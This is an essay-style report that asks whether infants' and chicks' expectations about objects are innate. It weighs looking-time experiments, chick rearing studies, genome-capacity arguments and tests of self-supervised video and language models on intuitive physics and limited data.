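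If those expectations only suit a world like ours, human learning may be specialised. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. He adds that what people call artificial general intelligence is "not general at all", because it means matching a narrow set of human capacities. To assess this argument, we need to know whether babies have such expectations before they could have learned them, and whether they would make humans narrow learners.

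### Core knowledge

The best-known list of these expectations comes from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. Her *core knowledge* hypothesis is that infants begin with a few separate systems, each representing one kind of thing. In 2007 she and Katherine Kinzler listed systems for objects, agents, number and space, and suggested a fifth for social partners. Her 2022 book *What Babies Know* lists six: objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings.

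Each system includes a few assumptions. In the object system, these are that things hold together, move along connected paths and don't pass through one another. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* says the agent system includes the assumptions that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently, so someone who reached over a wall for a toy should reach straight for it once the wall has gone. The number system is only approximate. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

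*Are prime numbers special?* describes these systems as available at birth and present in many species. But most of the evidence about humans comes from babies several months old.

### The rotating screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that young babies lack object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when hidden. If you cover a toy with a cloth in front of a seven-month-old, the baby doesn't try to lift the cloth, although it can lift cloths and grasp toys. Babies start searching at about nine months. Many researchers have confirmed this behavior, but they disagree about the reason. A baby has to lift the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and Piaget himself found that babies don't combine actions this way until about nine months. Younger babies may know where the toy is but be unable to plan how to reach it.

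Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a test that required only looking. They showed 21 babies, aged about five and a half months, a screen that lay flat on a surface and swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the babies lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. Then they put a yellow box behind the screen, so that the screen hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the impossible event, it carried on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had disappeared, and then swung back to reveal the box still in place. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch the babies' view to an identical screen with no box behind it.)

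The babies had already seen the 180-degree swing many times. If they forgot about the box once it was out of sight, the 120-degree swing should have interested them more, because it was new. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible 180-degree swing. They showed no such preference when the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path. Baillargeon and her co-authors concluded that the babies knew the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen.

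Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same preference in babies of four and a half months. Babies who saw the two swings without any box looked equally long at both. At three and a half months, only the babies who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event.

### Surprise or familiarity?

Babies who have only partly taken in a scene often prefer to see more of it rather than something new. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued that this preference could explain the original result, since the impossible event contained the familiar 180-degree swing. They varied which events the babies saw first and found that familiarity and novelty explained how long the babies looked, while impossibility made no detectable difference. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reached a similar conclusion with eight-month-olds in the same year.

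Baillargeon replied that babies who see the impossible event during habituation may become confused. Bogartz et al. (2000) pointed out in response that neither team had found any difference in looking during the habituation trials. If babies are surprised when a screen passes through a box, they should have looked longer at that event from the start.

I don't think familiarity explains all the results, though. If it did, the babies who habituate slowly should have looked longer at the impossible event, because they would still want to see more of the familiar swing. At three and a half months, the fast habituators did so instead. A preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared when there was no box. A sceptic could answer that the box makes the scene harder to take in, so babies return to the part they know.

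Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that researchers were inferring too much from how long babies look at a scene. For example, a baby might look longer because the scene doesn't match a fading visual trace of the box. The baby wouldn't need to believe that hidden objects continue to exist.

Apparently nobody has repeated the rotating-screen study on a large scale, and results from other well-known infant studies give some reason for caution. *An Investigation of Mental Rotation* reports two failed attempts, with 166 babies in total, to repeat a finding that babies can rotate shapes in their minds. In 2024 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported that 37 laboratories had tested whether babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way. The babies chose the helper only about half the time. These failures don't refute the work on objects, which includes many kinds of event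 besides the rotating screen. Baillargeon's review *Infants' Physical World* (2004) describes babies of two and a half months who detect a violation when a toy mouse disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

Even so, a baby of that age has been awake for about 600 hours, which is long enough to see many things vanish and come back. Babies also seem to lack some expectations about hidden things at birth. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke found that four-month-olds who see the two ends of a rod moving together behind a block treat it as one rod. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns treat the ends as two separate pieces. Either this expectation matures after birth or babies learn it, and it is hard to tell which by studying babies in ordinary homes.

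### Chicks in an artificial world

Chicks are easier to study because experimenters can control everything they see from the moment they hatch. Chicks also become attached to the first conspicuous moving object they see, a process called imprinting, and try to stay close to it. In 1998 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hid this object behind one of two screens, and five-day-old chicks went to the correct screen. Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara later let chicks choose between a board lying flat and a board sloping upwards. The chicks preferred the sloping board, the only one that could have had a solid object behind it.

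In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested how much these expectations depend on experience. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one alone with two screens showing a red object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room and was never hidden. The chicks ate loose grain because a heap of grain, unlike a solid object, doesn't keep its shape.

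After four days, the researchers began hiding the object. In some trials, it moved behind one of two virtual screens. In others, a screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and carried it back to one side. Each chick completed more than 700 trials. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of them did so when the screen had moved.

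Wood and colleagues then raised eight more chicks, four in each of two worlds. In the natural world, an object that went behind one of two screens always reappeared there, while in the unnatural world it always reappeared behind the other screen. After thousands of these events, all eight chicks still searched behind the screen where they had last seen the object go, even though the four in the unnatural world had never seen it come back from there.

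This is strong evidence that chicks don't need to see objects disappear and return in order to search for them sensibly, but weaker evidence that they believe hidden objects still exist. A chick that simply followed whatever had moved last, whether the object or the screen, would also have passed. The sample was also small, although each chick provided a lot of data.

Experience does matter in other ways. Earlier studies found that chicks raised with objects that *visibly* jumped from place to place were later worse at finding hidden objects. Wood and colleagues also suggest that some learning may happen inside the egg. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity spread across its retina. Like real objects, these waves have edges, hold together and move along continuous paths, so they could prepare the brain to expect objects.

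Mammals have retinal waves too, so something similar could happen in humans. But a chick has to follow its mother within a day or two of hatching, while a human baby can't follow anyone for months and has far more time to learn. Wood and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to animals that mature slowly and learn more flexibly. The chick studies refute the idea that such an expectation must come from watching objects disappear, but they don't show that human babies get it the same way chicks do.

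### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much adults rely on expectations about objects. They designed a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. Each version had 120 players, who were told only which keys to press and to finish quickly.

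| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the 4.7-minute version, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| As in the 4.3-minute version, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
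| All the visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

To test whether the altered games were just harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it was built to treat a pattern as meaning the same thing wherever it appears.

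The slowdown in the hardest version may be an underestimate, because many players gave up and the slowest were probably the most likely to do so. But the players who stayed finished. People made roughly 3,000 inputs a minute in a simpler game, and at that rate twenty minutes would be about 60,000 inputs. The program needed about four million on that simpler game. So even without most of their visual cues, people learned much faster than this 2018 program, although they still knew about gravity and that games have goals.

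Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating, matter more than specific ones, such as that keys open doors. I don't think this follows from their numbers. Replacing the game's objects with plain blocks raised the time from 1.8 minutes to 4.3, a factor of 2.4. Adding decoys to the plain-block version raised it from 4.3 minutes to 7.7, a factor of 1.8. The decoys added slightly more minutes (3.4 against 2.5), so the ranking depends on whether we compare ratios or differences.

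The study also can't show which expectations are innate. Nobody is born knowing about keys, doors or ladders, which are inventions. Dubey and colleagues note that babies seem to acquire the expectations in order of their importance in the game, starting with objects at around two months. But an expectation that appears early may still be learned, and with only three or four items to rank, the two orders could easily match by chance.

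### How much fits in a genome

Another approach is to ask how much knowledge a baby could possibly inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four kinds, so each takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome holds at most

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}.$$

The brain has about $10^{11}$ nerve cells and $10^{14}$ synapses. Specifying which cell a synapse connects to means picking one out of $10^{11}$, which takes about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

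$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

or about 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any connection is. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador rounds this up to at least a million.) By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and a table of which ones connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table two thousand times over.

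Human genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one, but experience need not supply nearly everything, because a short rule can specify a huge network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" works for a grid of any size. Much of the detail in an adult brain may also be random and make little difference to what the person can do.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules can also encode a specific skill. Zador was one of the team. They used a large artificial network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, and a small "genomic" network with 1,973. The small network takes the labels of any two cells in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeated three steps about 500 times:

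1. Train the large network briefly on digits.
2. Train the small network to predict the large network's connections.
3. Replace all those connections with the small network's predictions.

At the end, a large network built entirely from the small one recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training of its own. A network with random connections would recognise about 10 per cent, and a fully trained one recognises about 98. Stored at 32 bits per number, the small network takes up less than 8 kilobytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the human genome's capacity. A genome therefore has room for strong expectations about objects, though it must also specify the rest of the body.

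The procedure isn't a realistic model of evolution, because it copies what each network has learned back into the "genes", whereas evolution in animals has to work by selection. But other researchers have produced innate abilities by searching over simple wiring rules. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass in which evolving only the connection probabilities between cell types produced networks that could control movement.

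Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their networks, each a chain of modules, had to judge whether the most recent n digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, for every n from 2 to 40. With 80 cells in each module, the links between 39 modules contain 243,200 connections, but a small network with a few thousand adjustable numbers could generate them all. When the modules were small, the generated connections also withstood random damage better than connections trained one by one. The large networks still had to learn how to turn their activity into answers, so the generated connections didn't provide the whole skill.

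All this shows that compact genes *can* encode strong biases, but not which biases human genes encode. These may include a very flexible way of learning. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported rerouting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Michael Nielsen explains in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, part of his book Neural Networks and Deep Learning, that this area developed a rough version of the map normally found in the visual cortex, and that the ferrets could use it to respond to lights. This suggests that different brain areas share a way of learning. It doesn't refute LeCun's prediction about a scrambled optic nerve, because the team rerouted the fibres as a bundle and didn't shuffle them at random.

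### What "innate" means

People use "innate" to mean at least four things: unlearned, universal in the species, fixed early in life, or shaped by natural selection. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

| Trait | Unlearned | Universal | Fixed early | Shaped by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green colour blindness | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Puberty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
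| A childhood accent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Knowing that the sun rises every day | No | Nearly | No | No |

In 2006 the philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson reviewed more than twenty proposed definitions of "innate" and found none entirely satisfactory. Part of the difficulty is that genes never act alone. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* points out that even a gene that "codes" for a protein produces it only under the right conditions, so it is partly a metaphor to say that the genome encodes a trait.

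If retinal waves train a chick's brain to expect objects, the expectation is in one sense learned. But the chick's own body produces the waves, in much the same way in every normal egg, and evolution presumably shaped the process. Under the definition used in this report, the expectation would still be innate, because it doesn't come from the chick's experience of the world. By contrast, a chick that becomes attached to a particular red object has learned from experience which object to follow, although evolution supplied the tendency to become attached to something.

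Innate and learned abilities also depend on each other. When young rats first leave the nest, they already have brain cells that respond to particular places, but each rat still has to learn the layout of its own surroundings. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the more useful question is usually how innate and learned factors interact.

We can decide whether humans are general without settling what "innate" means, because a fixed expectation limits later learning in the same way whether it came from genes, retinal waves or the first month of life. Breadth of learning depends on which patterns the expectation makes easier to learn, and on whether the learner can give it up when it turns out to be wrong.

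### Do innate expectations make a learner narrow?

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs some bias, but some biases harm a learner more than others. Suppose a ball that goes behind one of ten screens may come out from behind any of them, always following the same rule. There are $10^{10}$ possible rules. A learner with no preference among them has to see the ball go behind every screen before it knows the rule. Two other learners, by contrast, expect the ball to come out where it went in.

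The *rigid* learner never abandons the natural rule. In our world it gets everything right without any examples, but it fails under every other rule. The *flexible* learner puts half its confidence in the natural rule and spreads the rest evenly over all $10^{10}$ rules. It also gets everything right in our world from the start. If the ball comes out somewhere else, the flexible learner drops the natural rule at once and is then in the same position as the learner with no preference, so its bias causes at most one extra mistake.

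The chicks in the unnatural world behaved like the rigid learner. Thousands of examples weren't enough to teach them the rule "it comes out from behind the other screen", which is so simple that a short program could learn it from a few. This is a real case of an expectation narrowing what an animal can learn.

Humans seem more flexible, at least once they are past infancy. In the video game Pac-Man, a character who leaves the maze on the left reappears on the right, and players learn this almost immediately. They still expect ordinary objects to stay where they are, because they can apply different rules in different places.

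Some expectations are harder to overcome. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube. The ball goes straight, but many students drew a curve, including some who had studied physics. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel found in 2012 that adults are slower and less accurate at judging scientific statements that conflict with childhood intuitions, even when they learned the science long ago. These people could still learn the science, but their earlier ideas made it harder and never quite went away.

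Expectations can also let people learn things they otherwise never could. A child who already divides the world into objects has far fewer possible meanings to consider when someone points and says "cup". *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes core knowledge as a starting point for school subjects that people invented much later. For example, the innate number system can't distinguish 8 dots from 9, but children who learn to count can, and some go on to learn algebra.

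The artificial networks show both effects. When Shuvaev and colleagues started a network on recognising clothes with the connections that had worked for digits, it learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections. They also trained a deeper network on photographs of things such as cats and cars, then reused only some of its layers to learn house numbers. Reusing the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, sped up learning, but reusing only the last two, which are specific to the original categories, slowed it down. So a bias can make a learner broader in practice if it favours something that many tasks share, but makes it narrower if it favours the details of one task.

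Expectations about solid objects and goals help with a very wide range of the tasks people care about, from cooking to surgery. They help much less with patterns unrelated to objects, such as those in encrypted messages. Core knowledge would therefore probably count in favour of generality if that means breadth of learning over ordinary human tasks. It would make little difference to universality, which humans don't have anyway.

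People's expectations can still make them miss things. Dubey and colleagues made another simple game that showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All thirty players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her without exploring, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. But anyone told about the hidden rewards could have collected them on the next attempt.

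## How much can be learned from unlabelled data

Researchers can also use neural networks to test whether people need innate expectations about objects. They can't raise a baby who never sees an object, but they can train a network with only weak biases on nothing but raw video and test what it predicts. If its predictions are consistent with hidden objects still being there, that expectation needn't be innate. If the network fails, or needs thousands of times as much video as a baby gets, babies probably start with something it lacks.

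These studies use self-supervised learning, in which the data supplies its own answers. It has three main forms.

### Words, pixels and representations

Most language models predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a text reads "the cup fell off the table and broke", and the model gives "broke" a probability of 1/4 before seeing it. Its loss on that word is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.26, the loss falls to 1.94 bits. After trillions of tokens, a model that has learned facts about cups will have a lower loss than one that has learned only grammar.

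In the second form, a network fills in hidden patches of a picture or video. VideoMAEv2, for example, divides a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long. The training program hides most of the blocks, and the network predicts their pixels from the rest.

Predicting pixels works badly when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball rolls behind a post and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. Each pixel is 1 if it shows the ball and 0 if it doesn't, and the network's penalty is the square of its error. If the network always predicts a ball on the left, its average penalty is 0.5 for each pixel where a ball might appear. If it predicts 0.5 on both sides, the penalty is only 0.25. Training therefore favours a picture of two faint balls, even though only one ball ever appears. Much of a real video is unpredictable in this way, including the movement of leaves.

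LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, is the third form. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor then estimates the representation of the hidden part, rather than its pixels. If $f$ is the encoder, $p$ the predictor and $\bar f$ a second encoder that supplies the right answer, the loss is

$$\lVert\, p(f(\text{visible part})) - \bar f(\text{hidden part}) \,\rVert_1,$$

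which means the sum of the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs. The representation can include the fact that there is a tree and leave out the position of each leaf.

If both encoders gave the same list of numbers for every video, every prediction would be perfect but the network would have learned nothing. To discourage this, the training program adjusts only $f$ and $p$ directly. It makes $\bar f$ a copy that follows $f$ slowly, typically moving 0.2 per cent of the way towards it after each step.

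### Testing a network the way psychologists test babies

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA, a video version of this architecture, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They trained their main version on about two million videos, including people playing sports, short clips of hands moving things, and some 15 years' worth of tutorials on subjects such as cooking.

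They then showed the network pairs of videos that differed in one respect, which made one of them impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one video but never reappears in the other. The network predicted the representation of the next frames from the frames before them, and the researchers measured how far the prediction was from the representation of the actual frames. They called this error *surprise* and counted the video with the higher average surprise as the network's choice of the impossible one, which guessing would get right half the time.

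V-JEPA chose correctly for 98 per cent of the pairs in a test called IntPhys, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel, which uses real film. VideoMAEv2 and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. (Both language models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what newer ones can do.)

The table gives the average scores of five smaller copies of V-JEPA, trained only on tutorials, and of 20 untrained networks.

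| Property | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects move along connected paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Unsupported objects fall off platforms | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
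| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training made no clear difference on colour, collisions or solidity (the rule that objects can't pass through one another). The untrained networks should have scored 50 per cent but didn't, so some pairs in GRASP must contain clues unrelated to physics.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their network scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys even when it was trained on only 128 hours of video tutorials. A baby of two and a half months has been awake for about 600 hours. But training always lasted for the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

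The scores also favour the network because, for each property, the researchers tried several settings for how many frames it could use and reported the best. They say that a fixed setting of two frames lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a much larger drop on GRASP, to 50.7 per cent, when the network had to predict 14 frames from two. The GRASP result therefore looks fragile, although the two teams' procedures may have differed in other ways.

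### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test more realistic, with detailed scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries on. To be physically possible, the ball must change course if there is a brick and carry on if there isn't, so a network can't succeed just by preferring one kind of movement.

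| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The real gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because people judged one video at a time, whereas V-JEPA only needed a higher surprise score for the impossible video in each pair. The main-set scores are also each model's best of several runs. Short memory is one likely reason for the poor results. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at once, so it may have no information left about a hidden object by the time the object should reappear.

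A more basic problem is that prediction error may not measure surprise about physics at all. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, with or without the platform. The average error was therefore consistent with physics for the gap but not for the platform, seemingly for the same reason. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) found something similar in films of objects escaping from a closed hand. The error rose and fell with the amount of movement, and didn't peak at the moment people found surprising.

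This is like the dispute over how long babies look at a rotating screen. A baby may look longer because a scene is new or complicated, and a network's error may rise because a movement is hard to predict.

The network might still contain information about physics that its prediction error doesn't reveal. To check, researchers can use labelled examples to train a small separate program to read the answer from the network's representations. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that one such program scored 78.4 per cent on IntPhys 2 with V-JEPA 2, while a simpler one scored only 41.2 per cent. The better program scored 76.5 per cent with VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. All these scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 51, which suggests that the test had only 51 items and that the two networks' scores differed by one answer. So it isn't clear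 that predicting representations teaches a network more physics than predicting pixels.

The highest score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method without any training on video. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) gave each frame to networks trained only on still images. These networks represent each frame as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a video traces a path through that space. Impossible events tend to make the path more jagged. Four networks used separately scored between 58.8 and 61.7 per cent on the main set. A majority vote among them scored 77.5 per cent, and taking the most confident network's answer scored 93.3 per cent.

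It is too early to treat this as a solution. If four networks are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote with a coin toss for ties will be right only about 65 per cent of the time. At least one of the four will be right 97 per cent of the time, but reaching that figure requires knowing which one to believe. A score of 93.3 per cent therefore requires confidence to be an almost perfect guide to which network is right. The held-out set would be a better check because Meta keeps its answers private, as Meta's *Leaderboard* explains. Internò and colleagues don't claim that the networks represent physics, and they point out that a video played backwards gets the same score. The method would therefore give a video of a broken cup reassembling itself the same score as a video of the cup breaking.

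### Through a child's eyes

Tutorials are very different from what a baby sees, so several teams have used video from cameras on children's heads. The best-known collection, SAYCam, has 472 hours from three children, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) showed that a general-purpose learning method could extract useful visual categories from these recordings. In 2024 Orhan and Lake reported on networks trained on about 200 hours of one child's video. On average, the best of them did about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported on a network trained on 61 hours of one child's video and transcripts of the accompanying speech. Given a word and four pictures,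 it picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The speech helped much as labels would, although it was speech the child had actually heard.

Recognising a ball is different from expecting it to still exist when it is hidden behind a screen. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. They concluded that realistic video alone may not be enough, and suggested adding data on how the child moved. But in the same study V-JEPA 2 scored only 52 per cent, after training on about 3,700 times as much video. When every network scores close to chance, the test can't show whether one set of training videos is better than another.

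A newer design learns more from children's video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 868 hours of recordings from 34 children in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly add information about movement.

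Once the network is trained, the researchers can use it to find the edges of an object without any labels. They take a frame that shows, say, a mug, shift one small patch of the mug, and have the network predict the rest of the frame. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the mug. The network did this about as well as some programs trained on pictures in which people had outlined the objects by hand. It also scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates things. V-JEPA 2 did much worse on that test when it was trained only on the children's video.

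Even 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. But the physics test is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is. The network also works from only two frames and has no memory of earlier ones, so Aw and colleagues didn't test object permanence.

### Through a chick's eyes

Chicks and networks can be compared much more fairly, because both can learn from almost the same images. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) describes chicks raised in a chamber with a single object to look at. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an agent moving around it would see, and trained networks on those images alone. The networks were vision transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about images and a reputation for needing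 enormous amounts of data. Like the chicks, they learned to recognise the object from new angles.

In 2024 the same laboratory reported that similar networks also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks. This is good evidence that a newborn brain doesn't need much built-in knowledge of shapes to recognise things.

The networks did have one helpful bias. Their training rewarded them for giving similar representations to images that came close together in time, which works because what is in front of you now is usually what was there a moment ago. The experiment also tested recognition of a visible object. The same explanation may not work for the chicks that searched sensibly for a hidden object, because they had never seen anything disappear.

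### Hours and bytes

The table compares the amounts of visual experience.

| Learner | Hours |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA with its smallest training set | 128 |
| Aw and colleagues' network, one child's video | 132 |
| Baby of two and a half months | about 600 awake |
| Aw and colleagues' network, 34 children's video | 868 |
| Child of four | about 16,000 awake |
| V-JEPA with the full set of tutorials | about 130,000 |
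| V-JEPA 2 | more than 1.7 million |

Some networks trained on no more video than a child has seen can learn something about visible objects and, on the easier tests, hidden ones. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a hundred times as much video as a four-year-old has seen, and it is still far behind humans on IntPhys 2.

LeCun uses a calculation in bytes to argue that vision gives children an advantage over language models. He assumes that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours, that comes to

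$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

A large language model might learn from 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which is more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. On this estimate, a child has taken in as much data through the eyes by the age of four. LeCun has also used a visual data rate of 20 megabytes a second, which would give the child ten times as much.

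One objection is that most of those bytes are repetition. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but can act on only about 10. At 10 bits a second, 16,000 hours would amount to 72 megabytes, less than a tenth of what the human genome can hold. But that rate measures behaviour, and people may learn more than they act on, so the useful amount is very uncertain.

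LeCun replies that self-supervised learning requires repetition, because a network can't predict one part of the data from another if they have nothing in common. That is true, but the number of bytes still isn't a good measure of how much there is to learn. A million copies of the same photograph contain hardly any more information than one copy.

Children who are blind from birth are a harder problem for LeCun's argument, because they learn to talk, reason and find their way around without receiving any information through the optic nerve. Either touch and hearing must supply enough information, or children must need much less than his total suggests.

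### Counting words

Machines have clearly had more language data than humans. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. That is about as much language as a child receives by age 13, according to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023). A stricter category allows only 10 million. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has had roughly 300,000 times as much text as the 100-million-word limit.

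Many of the tests use pairs of sentences such as "the keys to the shed are here" and "the keys to the shed is here", and check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on the first competition, says that the winning models did better on its tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens. So a network can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. These tests cover only a small part of what Llama 2 could do, though, and learning grammar may take much less text than learning about the world.

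Computing power can partly make up for the shortage of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's score and the computation used to train it. Giving models pictures along with the text brought no improvement, though children presumably benefit from seeing what people are talking about. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the standard rules now allow at most ten passes through the text but don't limit computation. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category was a model that filled in hidden words and changed which ones it practised on during training.

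Children also get answers when they speak. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) mentions a newer category in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. This is closer to a conversation with a parent, but if the larger model was trained on trillions of words, the small model can indirectly learn some of what was in them from the larger model's replies.

Noam Chomsky, who has long argued that children are born with knowledge of grammar, objects that language models would learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, so their success shows nothing about humans. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this with the BabyLM text. They trained GPT-2 on ordinary English and on altered versions, such as one with the words of each sentence shuffled, and the model learned ordinary English more efficiently. So even a general-purpose network has some biases that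 suit human language, but a bias towards real over scrambled English is much weaker than the innate grammar Chomsky has in mind.

### What a success would prove

If a network learned everything about objects that a six-month-old seems to know, from the same amount of video, that would show that this knowledge can be learned from experience. It wouldn't show that babies learn it that way, because two systems can acquire the same ability differently. The chicks that searched for hidden objects show that evolution can provide what a network might learn from video.

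Nativists can also point to where the networks fail. In Baillargeon's test of solidity, babies of four and a half months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a box. V-JEPA did no better on solidity than an untrained network, even after training on 15 years of tutorial videos. Since babies succeed with far less experience, they may have some innate help.

Learning theorists can reasonably reply that V-JEPA learns only from video, whereas babies of that age have spent months bumping into things and putting them in their mouths. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a learner may need to interact with objects to learn how they interact with one another. V-JEPA is also handicapped by its short memory, which has nothing to do with innate knowledge. Researchers could test whether interaction matters by giving one of two otherwise identical networks a record of its own movements and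 seeing whether it learned about solidity sooner.

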